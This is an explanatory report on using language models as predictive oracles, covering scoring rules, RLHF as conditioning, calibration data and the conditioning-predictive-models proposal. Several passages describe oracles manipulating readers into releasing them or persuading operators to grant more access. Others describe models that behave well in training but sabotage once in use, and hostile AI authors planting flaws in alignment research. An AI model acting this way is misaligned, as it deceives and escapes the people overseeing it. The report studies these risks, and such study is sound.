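# Using a language model as a predictive oracle: which questions are well specified and what the answers can be used for

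## What a predictive oracle is and what makes a question to it well specified

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, start out close to this, because developers first train them to predict text, and at that stage they return only predictions. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, accordingly count generative models, the wider family that includes language models, as types of oracle. A model at this stage, before any training on instructions or rewards, is called a base model. Chat assistants are the product of that later training, so a claim about pure predictors may not apply to them.

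An oracle is predictive when its answer should match a definite quantity or probability distribution, called the prediction target. The target may be the next word of a document, tomorrow's share price or the probability that a statement is true. The reliability and usefulness of the answers depend heavily on the target.

### Where the idea comes from

In a mailing-list message, *Re: Passive AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) argued that the goal of answering a question under a few simple constraints seems easier to specify than the goal in a rival proposal, an AI that would remake the world in accordance with "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. His example of a simpler goal was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using given circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten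 pages. People could then ask what would happen if they did various things, or ask for drugs to cure cancer, before anyone launched an AI that transforms the world by itself. Bostrom said he had no settled opinion on whether this option was preferable.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and examines ways of controlling one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) summarises this oracle as a system with human or greater intelligence that runs on a confined piece of hardware, reads background information through a read-only module, and can be reset to an earlier state. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that such a system may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still dangerous.

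Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with the genie, which carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, and the sovereign, which pursues long-range objectives on its own. According to a reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), the genie seems more dangerous than the oracle, because anyone who would have to confine a genie physically might do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints. But this ranking is uncertain, because each type can more or less emulate the others, and an oracle that works exactly as intended still serves whoever asks the questions.

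Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, objected to the claim, often made by people who propose an oracle, that it would need no goals because it would "just answer questions". He argued that a powerful question-answerer has to decide what to find out and how to think, and that it needs strong optimisation to do this and to pick a correct answer out of an enormous space of possible ones. The objection best fits a system that plans its own learning. A language model does not do this during training, because an outside procedure adjusts its parameters to fit a body of text. But that procedure is itself a strong optimiser, and much of the dispute over safety is about whether it leaves anything goal-like inside the finished model.

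People also read an oracle's answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) model this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Their oracle chooses one output from a set. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one of these outputs would lead its readers to release the oracle, and release brings the highest possible reward. Any capable reward-maximiser would then choose that output, however well it is contained. The argument requires the reward to depend on what happens after somebody reads the answer. Their counterfactual oracle is meant to remove that dependence by earning reward only when nobody reads its answer.

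Kenton and colleagues make the modern case for restriction, arguing that a system that can only produce text is less able to take control of its environment and so is "arguably safer" than one that acts physically. They grant that a sufficiently intelligent system might persuade its operators to give it more access, and that the distinction is fuzzy because someone could connect the text output to physical machinery. A short program that runs a model's text as computer commands can turn an oracle into an agent, so whether a system is an oracle depends as much on how people use it as on the system itself.

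Bostrom's original argument has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a system that only answers questions can do less harm. The second is that "answer this question accurately" is an easier goal to write down than "make the world good". How far the second part holds for a language model depends on what the model's answers consist of and what training rewards.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

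A language model works on tokens, each of which is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a single character. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as fragments that may each be a token. Many developers build the list of tokens by byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains this procedure with an alphabet of three letters. The most frequent adjacent pair in the string *abcababc* is *ab*, so the procedure adds a new symbol, *d*, for that pair, and the string becomes *dcddc*. The most frequent pair is now *dc*, and replacing it with *e* shortens the string to *ede*. The same procedure, run on large collections of text from the internet, expands an alphabet on the order of a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens.

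Given some text, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, together with a probability that the text ends there. The text that the user supplies is the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The match ended in a" and the model gives "draw" a probability of 0.6. After "draw" it gives a full stop 0.5, and after the full stop it gives 0.4 to the end of the text. The probability that the whole continuation is "draw." and nothing more is the product, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. For any three tokens *a*, *b* and *c* in order, the rule is

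P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b),

where the bar means "given", and longer texts only add factors. Next-token probabilities thus fix a probability for every possible text.

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) works in the other direction, starting from a probability distribution over complete strings and deriving the next-token probabilities from it. The probability of a token after a prompt is the probability that a text begins with the prompt and then that token, divided by the probability that a text begins with the prompt. This is ordinary conditioning, which means narrowing a distribution to the cases that fit some given information. For a base model, a prompt is evidence about which text this is, even when it is worded as a command. If the distribution gives the prompt a probability of zero, the division is undefined,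 and the paper's convention is that the text ends immediately with probability 1. Any other convention would be equally consistent with the distribution.

To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The result is one sample from a distribution, and the whole distribution is the model's full answer. The single most probable text can be a misleading summary of it. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable record of ten tosses is ten heads in a row, but that record turns up in fewer than 3% of trials.

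### Why training favours honest probabilities

Training compares the model's probabilities with existing text. The usual measure is the logarithmic score, which *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) defines as the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The score is zero when that probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Maximum-likelihood training, the standard method for language models, amounts to maximising this score over the training text.

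The logarithmic score is proper. A scoring rule has this property if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Suppose that rain has a probability of 0.7. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who reports 0.7 can expect

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611,

while one who reports 0.9 can expect

0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 = −0.765.

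The bolder forecast scores slightly higher when it rains and much lower when it stays dry. An overly cautious report of 0.5 also lowers the expected score, to −0.693. The expected score for a report *r* is 0.7 ln *r* + 0.3 ln (1 − *r*), and its slope, 0.7/*r* − 0.3/(1 − *r*), is zero only at *r* = 0.7.

Some scoring rules that look sensible reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7, and their score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Reporting 0.7 would score 0.58 on average, while claiming that rain is certain would score 0.70.

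Other proper rules also reward honest prediction, such as the Brier score, which penalises squared errors. Shao and colleagues explain that the logarithmic score is the standard choice in language modelling because it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of what actually occurred. The Brier score also needs the probabilities of all the alternatives, and with ten thousand tokens there are 10^400 possible texts of a hundred tokens, too many for any computer to go through. The logarithmic score of a whole text is also the sum of its tokens' scores, so a model that gets every next-token probability right gets the distribution over whole texts right. Shao and colleagues apply other rules by scoring each token separately, and *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses other strictly proper rules for a design whose likelihood is infeasible to compute.

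### Three conditions on a target

Properness gives only a limited guarantee that the oracle will tell the truth. The calculation about rain assumes that there is a true probability and that it stays fixed while the report varies. The expected score in training is also an average over the texts in the training distribution, so the score by itself does not constrain what the model returns for a prompt that never occurs there.

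"Well specified" has no standard meaning in writing on oracles. The working definition used here turns these three presuppositions into conditions. A prediction target is well specified if:

1. something settles the right answer;
2. the answer given does not shift it, or a rule fixed in advance deals with the shift;
3. training bears on the questions that people will ask.

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply a strict version of the requirement that something settle the answer. They restrict their counterfactual oracle to questions that its users can specify fully, so that an automatic system can later grade the answer. For example, "will this medical treatment work?" draws out useful information only if somebody actually gives the treatment and records what happens on the occasions when the system grades the answer. A better design can sometimes supply a missing standard for grading. If a funder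 asks which of several research projects is most likely to succeed and then funds only the one the oracle names, the funder has nothing to compare that project with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project, chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The judgement of which did better, and by how much, can be subjective, as long as somebody makes it.

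A question with a checkable outcome can still be poorly specified if the answer changes that outcome. Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone is not enough to determine which one the oracle should give. "Predict the market" has no single right answer until someone specifies whether the forecast is for a market in which investors have heard it. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that, when people always see an oracle's answers, good questions are those whose answers do not depend on being known. They consider the worst questions to be those where naming a possibility is enough to make it likely.

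The condition about training is the easiest to overlook, because the model returns a confident-looking distribution for any prompt. On a prompt unlike anything in its training, the answer depends on how the model happens to generalise. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of misspecification, alongside mistakes in the training data and in the training process, because the designer has not specified what the system should do outside the training distribution. The condition is a matter of degree. A new news story resembles millions of old ones, but training could not have scored the model on anything like a textbook dated a century from now.

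"Predict how this text continues" is a better specified instruction for an oracle than "answer this question truthfully and helpfully". If the document already exists, its next token determines the correct answer, and the prediction can't change it. Training consists of an immense number of such cases. The second instruction depends on a standard that no document contains. A system rewarded only for accuracy could fill its answer with true details that are easy to predict but don't interest the person asking. To rule out such answers, somebody has to specify what would help that person, which requires describing human intent. Kenton and colleagues argue that alignment is hard in large part because it is difficult to define and measure what a human wants, and a system can exploit gaps in the definition it is given. Text prediction largely avoids this problem. A good predictor still needs some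 understanding of people's intentions, because they shape what people write, but its designer doesn't have to define them.

The price is that a well-specified target may be useless. Suppose that 40% of the replies to a certain medical question on a public forum are wrong. A perfect predictor of that forum gives a wrong reply 40% of the time, and it has made no error by the standard it was built to meet. The questions that Bostrom hoped to put to an oracle, about what would follow from various courses of action, are worth far more and are much harder to pin down. The possible targets differ on both counts:

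- Text: how a given document continues.
- Text in a described situation: what someone would write if the circumstances set out in the prompt held.
- A person's conclusion: what a particular person would write, answer or decide, perhaps after long thought.
- Future events: whether, when or how much something will happen.
- The results of each option: what would follow if a decision-maker took one course or another.
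- The truth of a statement: how probable it is that a claim is true, whoever makes it, which is the target of Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI.

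## Predicting text: what training settles and what it leaves open

A base model learns to estimate how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far and the assumption that the text comes from the training distribution. After "The capital of Australia is", the model is therefore trained to predict whatever follows those words in the kinds of text the developers collected. Some people write "Sydney", so a perfect predictor gives "Sydney" some probability, and gives it more when the prompt seems carelessly written.

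The prompt also counts as something that somebody wrote. *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the example of a prompt that begins "Hi I'm Lukas and". The model predicts what comes next when a person has written those words, not what a random person would type on discovering that they had just typed them, which would be much stranger.

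### The dispute over GPT-3's objective

In an online discussion of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, alignment researchers tried to pin down its "base objective", the goal against which training scores a model. One participant listed these candidates:

- predict the next word;
- predict the next word, supposing that the text is typical internet text from 2019;
- predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random draw from GPT-3's dataset, with the weights its developers gave to each part;
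- do the same for a dataset without the texts that GPT-3 happened never to see, with weights that match what it did see.

The versions that refer to the dataset come closest to what OpenAI did, but they don't define good performance on a prompt outside the dataset. The participant wanted to know whether GPT-3 might have learned a different goal that matches the base objective in training but departs from it in use. If the base objective is undefined outside the dataset, such a departure is impossible by definition.

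Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the dataset version is correct and its consequence is harmless. If a text was not in the dataset, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on it, only about what signal it would have received if OpenAI had included it. He thought looking for the base objective was the wrong approach. He would rather ask developers what kind of model they hope to get and why their training should produce it instead of, say, a deceptive one.

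Hubinger's reply is right about training, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the model as an oracle, because nearly every prompt they write is absent from the dataset. Many of these prompts still have a right answer in a looser sense, because they come from the same kinds of source as the dataset. The model constantly predicts new text from these sources during training, because developers of large models have mostly made a single pass through their data, so the model predicts each text before it has learned from it. But a prompt that those sources could not have produced has probability zero under the training distribution, so the distribution doesn't define a continuation for it.

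Defining a right answer for an odd prompt requires imagining far more text than exists. *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* offers several ways to do this. One is to start from a universal prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can express, and update it on the training data. Another is to ask how humans would generalise if they became very good at predicting the training text. The most elaborate considers every future that quantum chance could have produced from some past moment, such as the birth of the internet. It keeps the futures in which somebody in 2020 trained a model with GPT-3's architecture on exactly GPT-3's data, and uses the texts those researchers held back for testing. This gives many odd prompts a definite answer, but a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number from a public factoring challenge, might appear in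 those texts only in very strange futures.

These definitions can disagree about the same prompt. A commenter on the post concluded that "prediction" is not a clearly specified target until someone also supplies a prior. Another post on the forum, *formal inner alignment prospectus*, makes the more general claim that objective, data and prior form a unit, and that a change in one is equivalent to a change in another. A neural network's architecture and training procedure supply its prior implicitly, as an inductive bias, which is a tendency to settle on some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.

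### Equal loss, different answers

Training minimises an error called the loss, which gives no weight to a text that never occurs, so two models can have exactly the same loss and continue that text differently. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, demonstrated this with an artificial language whose texts follow two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s are equal, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The prompt *abaa* already breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero. A model could still add *bb* to make the numbers equal, or continue in any other way, without changing its loss.

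Researchers trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and gave it eight-letter prompts that broke the language's rules. It balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did. They then trained one version with extra data that encouraged balancing and another with data that discouraged it. All the models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test texts but balanced the letters at widely different rates.

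Real prompts usually have a tiny probability rather than a probability of zero, but errors on them still barely affect the average loss. Suppose a prompt occurs in one text in a billion, and a model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.01 when it should give 0.99. The error adds ln 99, or about 4.6, to the loss on that text, but less than five billionths to the average. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified model of language, they take a distribution that has this ability and construct an arbitrarily close one that gives the wrong answer on prompts made of enough examples.

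The plain model carried over one rule of its small language nearly half the time, although nothing in the loss rewarded this. The experiment therefore does not show that networks generalise badly. But a low average loss is no evidence about rare prompts, such as those that claim a future date, and anyone who relies on answers to them needs separate evidence.

### Why the answer should be a distribution

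Johannes Treutlein, an alignment researcher, gives an example of how the single most likely text can mislead. A model assigns equal probability to continuing a prompt as an honest news article or as a fictional story, but there is only one plausible story and there are many possible articles. If there are a thousand equally likely articles, the story has a probability of 0.5 and each article has a probability of 0.0005. A system that returns the most probable text always returns the story, while one that samples from the distribution returns an article half the time.

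Lowering a common setting called temperature moves a system from the second behaviour towards the first. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour likely tokens. If a program applied a temperature of 0.5 to whole texts, it would square each text's probability and then rescale. Before rescaling, the story's weight would be 0.25 and the articles' combined weight would be 0.00025, so the story would appear 99.9% of the time. Programs apply temperature token by token, which gives somewhat different numbers but distorts the probabilities in the same direction.

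A distribution also lets a user see how unsure the model is and compare several samples. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that even in translation, where a reader wants only one text, the single most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution find better ones.

### Harmful hypotheses about who wrote the text

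To predict a text well, a model has to infer something about its source. On unusual prompts, where different sources can fit the data equally well, the model's inductive bias determines which one it infers. Some researchers worry that this bias could favour harmful sources.

The worry comes from work on universal priors. A standard universal prior includes every program that could have generated the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs describe whole worlds in which intelligent beings could arise. Those beings might make their program's output match the data for as long as anyone is checking, then change it once people act on the predictions, to gain influence over the world that uses the predictor.

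Treutlein describes how this might look in a language model. The model might come to treat every sufficiently intelligent author on AI alignment as secretly trying to build an unsafe AI. Or it might infer that its text comes from a simulation whose controller could change the text at any point. Such a model would predict ordinary documents as well as any other, but if it were asked to continue a new paper on AI safety, its actual prediction would be sabotage.

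A false hypothesis of this kind could be simpler than the truth. The true hypothesis has to describe a world and then use further bits to specify where in that world the observed data lie. A harmful hypothesis can save some of those bits by favouring one particular stream of data. Saving 20 bits would give it about a million times more initial weight. Treutlein replies that this saving shrinks for a language model, which has to produce the right continuation for every prompt. The complexity of specifying the data is spread over all prompts, and a harmful hypothesis may end up as complex as a harmless one. But he adds that a model of human writing already needs to represent scheming and deceit, so a few more deceivers may add very little complexity.

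The size of this risk is unknown, because neither side has counted the bits and a neural network does not weight programs by their length. *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* argues that the target, at least, is sound. A hypothesis that distorts its predictions to gain power predicts worse wherever it does this, so the best predictor of everything the model will ever meet cannot be harmful. But the post concedes that nobody can tell whether a given model is that best predictor, because a harmful hypothesis would also do well in training and testing. The target therefore fails this report's condition that training must bear on the questions people will ask.

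A model that would misbehave only in use has to detect when it is in use. As a precaution, Treutlein therefore suggests keeping prompts so close to ordinary training text that the model can't reliably tell them apart. This would not work against a model that could infer from its data how its developers train and use it.

### Reward training as conditioning

Few people use a base model directly. Developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then makes the answers that the second model scores highly more probable. It is not obvious that the resulting model still predicts anything.

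Korbak and colleagues show that it can, under one condition. Write p0(x) for the original model's probability of text *x*, p(x) for the new model's, and r(x) for the reward. If training maximises the average reward and nothing else, the best solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring texts, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, *b* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model and the old one, which measures how far the new distribution has moved. The quantity to maximise is

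Σ p(x) r(x) − b Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / p0(x)].

Because r(x) equals b ln exp(r(x)/b), the two sums combine into

−b Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / (p0(x) exp(r(x)/b))].

Apart from a constant, this is −b times the divergence between p and the distribution obtained by rescaling p0(x) exp(r(x)/b) so that it sums to 1. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best solution is

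p(x) = p0(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

where Z is the sum that does the rescaling.

Suppose there are only two possible texts, with original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1, and let *b* be 0.25. The first text has weight 0.9 × e^0 = 0.9 and the second has weight 0.1 × e^4 = 5.46. After rescaling, the second text has a probability of 5.46/6.36, or about 0.86.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(r/b) as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues require rewards that are never positive so that this factor can be read as a probability. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the example meets this requirement without changing the result. The factors become 0.018 and 1, as if someone had observed an event that has a probability of 1.8% given the first text and is certain given the second. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text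 is inoffensive, and *b* is 1, the trained model is exactly the old model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A *b* of 0.25 counts that evidence four times, as if four independent judges had all passed the text.

A user could get the same distribution by sampling from the old model and discarding texts at the appropriate rates. The target is therefore still a kind of text prediction, of what this source would have written given that the result scored well. A text can score well without being true. In two RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, the people comparing answers agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

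### Where the conditioning reading fails

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Treutlein and three colleagues, discusses the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the idea that a model trained with RLHF amounts to a conditioned version of its base model. This hypothesis may be false or uninformative for several reasons.

When the penalty is weak, the formula still holds, but knowing what the base model would have written can be almost no guide to what the trained model writes. Suppose *b* is 0.05, and a text has an original probability of one in a hundred million and a reward of 1, while its competitors all have a reward of 0. Its weight rises by a factor of e^20, about 485 million, and its new probability is about 0.83. With no penalty at all, every way of dividing the probability among the top-scoring texts scores equally well, so the objective no longer ties the trained model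 to the prior.

The prior may also not be the base model, because the penalty often measures distance from a model that developers have already trained on example answers (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The formula also describes only the ideal end point, which a real network may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance, and that a standard training algorithm already limits how far each step can move, so the absence of an explicit penalty isn't decisive either. Korbak and colleagues say their account doesn't explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence in one set of RLHF experiments.

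Many recent models are also trained on mathematics or programming problems, with an automatic checker marking their answers right or wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied such training to Qwen3-8B, an open model, and tested it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model's average confidence in its answers rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

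Conditioning could account for some of this. A perfect predictor of text, given that the text's answer is correct, puts no probability on wrong answers, so its probabilities no longer express doubt about which answer is correct. On a new problem, a trained model can still concentrate its probability just as sharply, but on a wrong answer. The results are also consistent with the model simply collapsing onto high-scoring texts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

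For the heavily reward-trained models of 2026, the conditioning reading is thus a hypothesis to check for each model. Whether it holds depends on the penalty, the starting model and the length of training. A system can fit this reading without being an oracle. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for an agent's whole course of actions, so a system that acts in the world can satisfy the same formula.

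### Calibration before and after later training

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Calibration is a useful check on whether a text predictor's probabilities mean anything. Studies from 2020 to 2023 found that base models are usually calibrated on single tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer, and OpenAI reported that later training made GPT-4 less calibrated.

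In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the test to free-form answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning, so they drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, regardless of size. Many of the models that had been trained further were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence.

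Their explanation relies on the loss. If a model were right only 60% of the time on questions where it was 70% confident, it could reduce its loss by lowering those probabilities, and training should make such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts to write. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they could not make this prediction, and their calibration broke down. The explanation also fits a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers both learned under a proper scoring rule, and both were better calibrated than a version trained further by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and does not use such a rule.

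In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They sorted predictions into bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives this average gap in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat format |
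|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Over the same steps, the assistants' average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but they became much worse at signalling when an answer was likely to be wrong. Most of this decline came from the training and a little from the chat format. Part of it is a bias towards their own answers. When asked whether an answer was true, the models gave it about 16 points more confidence if it appeared as their own reply than if the user had supplied it.

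How a user reads off the confidence also matters. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had base models judge each option in turn, the probability of the word "true" was off by about 10 points on average. When the same models wrote their confidence as a percentage, that percentage was off by 39 points. A base model that writes "90%" has predicted what a person would write there, which need not match its own probabilities.

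These measurements come from open models, because outsiders can compare an assistant with its base version only if the developer publishes both. They also cover questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on a test such as TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions. Wording also matters. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, varied less than the chat version when the researchers paraphrased a question.

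Later training does not have to destroy calibration. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to work through a problem and then state its confidence, with separate rewards for the reasoning and the stated confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary reward training. The stated confidence is then trained to match the chance that the answer is correct, rather than to predict text.

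### Why accurate prediction still produces false statements

Calibration does not stop a model from making things up. Suppose a model's training data contains no information about when a person was born, and the prompt is "Her birthday is". Documents nearly always follow these words with a date, so a good predictor gives a date too. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, it is perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from it is wrong 364 times out of 365. It is unlikely to produce "I don't know", which would be the honest reply to a question, because those words are an improbable continuation of the document.

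According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models learn to produce an answer, even a wrong one, rather than recognise that they don't know. Later training could teach a model to abstain, but common tests discourage this. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. Guessing someone's birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing, so developers who select models by their test scores favour the ones that guess. If a test deducted a point for each wrong answer, a guess would lose 363/365 of a point on average, and abstaining would score higher.

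## Describing a situation and predicting what would be written in it

Besides the opening of the text a user wants, a prompt can contain evidence about where that text came from, such as a date, a byline or a news report about the author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* bases a plan for using powerful models on such evidence. The user describes a situation in which people have done excellent work, and the model predicts what those people wrote. The paper's main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

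### How the proposal works

The plan treats a language model as a predictor of observations of the world, and the paper compares the source of these observations to a camera. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that turns events into training text, in which people write things, websites publish some of them, and developers collect and filter the results. What people write depends on what happens around them, so to predict this text very well, a model needs some picture of the world behind it, and not just of one author at a time. An earlier post on the Alignment Forum, *conditioning generative models with restrictions*, allows any observation that a sensor could in principle have made, including video and the contents of a memory card.

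Given a prompt, such a model estimates which states of the world would have produced the observations in it, then predicts what else someone would observe in those states. The model estimates the past as well as the future. For example, if somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably there yesterday. A user could use this by giving the model a prompt about a researcher who is starting a project and asking for a document the same researcher wrote a year later. To predict the document well, the model has to estimate what the researcher learned in between.

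However, the user can only supply observations, not facts. For example, a security camera might show a diamond in the vault only because a thief has put a screen in front of the lens. The same problem arises with research, as in the paper's example using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution. When the title also described the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The new title made the document more likely to claim success, but the claim could still be false.

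Some prompts describe situations that later occur, so the right answer eventually becomes known. For example, if a prompt describes next month's issue of a real journal, people can compare the prediction with the issue once it is published. If the situation never arises, the right answer depends on the choice of prior, as it does for the odd prompts discussed above.

### A textbook from 2060

Suppose that a user wants to read an alignment textbook from 2060 and types its title and date into a prompt. The training data contain many texts whose authors pretend to write from the future, and no texts that really come from it. A model can still give some weight to an authentic text, because it may be uncertain about when its developers stopped collecting data. For illustration, let authentic texts with that date have a prior weight of 10^−9 and fiction with that date a weight of 10^−5. The probability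 that the text is authentic is then

10^−9 / (10^−9 + 10^−5) ≈ 0.0001.

The model should write fiction 99.99% of the time. This would be an accurate prediction, and a more capable model would do the same. But the fiction would contain a present-day author's guesses about 2060, so the user would learn nothing about later research.

Saying in the prompt that the textbook is real doesn't help much, because fiction can say the same. Useful evidence has to be far less likely to accompany fiction than to accompany an authentic text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore suggests that developers attach the true date and web address to every training document, in special tags kept apart from the text itself. A user would then set the date in the tag. Suppose that authentic texts from 2060 always have the right tag, and that one in a million fictional ones is wrongly tagged with that date. The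 weight of fiction falls to 10^−5 × 10^−6 = 10^−11, and the probability of an authentic text rises to 0.99. If one in a thousand fictional texts were wrongly tagged, this probability would be only 0.09, because the tags have to overcome initial odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of fiction.

The paper also suggests adding other trusted observations, such as reviews in reliable newspapers or endorsements that researchers have signed cryptographically. Another option is to train the model on documents in order of date, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. But most of the time gaps in training would be short, and nothing would test the model's predictions several decades ahead.

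These repairs deal with fiction, but other explanations can take its place. The textbook has a prior weight of about one in a billion, so conditioning on it multiplies the weight of every explanation that survives by about a billion. Suppose the model mistakenly gives a weight of 10^−8 to the idea that someone tampered with the tags and wrote the textbook to deceive its readers. This error would not noticeably affect ordinary predictions. Once the user asks for the textbook, however, the idea becomes ten times as likely as the authentic text, with a probability of about 0.91. In general, if a user conditions on something with probability *p*, an error of size *e* in the original distribution can grow to about *e*/*p*. Training does little to remove errors on rare texts because they barely affect the average loss.

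The evidence on how models treat future dates is old and mixed. The paper describes informal tests in which GPT-3.5 judged whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 when it had accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date, which suggests that it treated texts from the future as fiction. However, it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted it again when the date was 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July and an article about midterm elections in years that had none. A model this insensitive to dates might not make good use of a timestamp. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions, so the tests don't show what text prediction alone would produce.

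### When the likeliest author is an AI

Even if the timestamp works, the textbook may not have a human author. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game was evidence of exceptional human players in 1990, but of a chess program by 2022. The same could happen with research. The better the text a user asks for, and the later its date, the more probability a good predictor should give to an AI author. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 ended a short article on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". OpenAI's later training may have encouraged this, but the model evidently gave an AI author a substantial probability.

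An AI author is a problem because it might be hostile. A hostile system could publish alignment research that looks convincing but contains a deliberate flaw, and a predictor that assigns high probability to such a document would produce its best imitation. This matters even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. It would be unwise to follow the advice of a human expert who was sincerely trying to write whatever a hostile superintelligence would write. This could make the plan circular, because predictions of future research are safe if future AI systems are mostly safe, which the research was supposed to bring about.

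*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes describing a situation that includes events that make it more likely that the author is human. The user might include reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, that investment in AI has collapsed, or that a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. The events can be undesirable, as long as they slow down AI and the model assigns them a reasonable probability. A shorter time span also leaves less time for someone to build a dangerous AI. But humans would be so unlikely to solve alignment completely within a year that a short deadline could make an AI author more likely.

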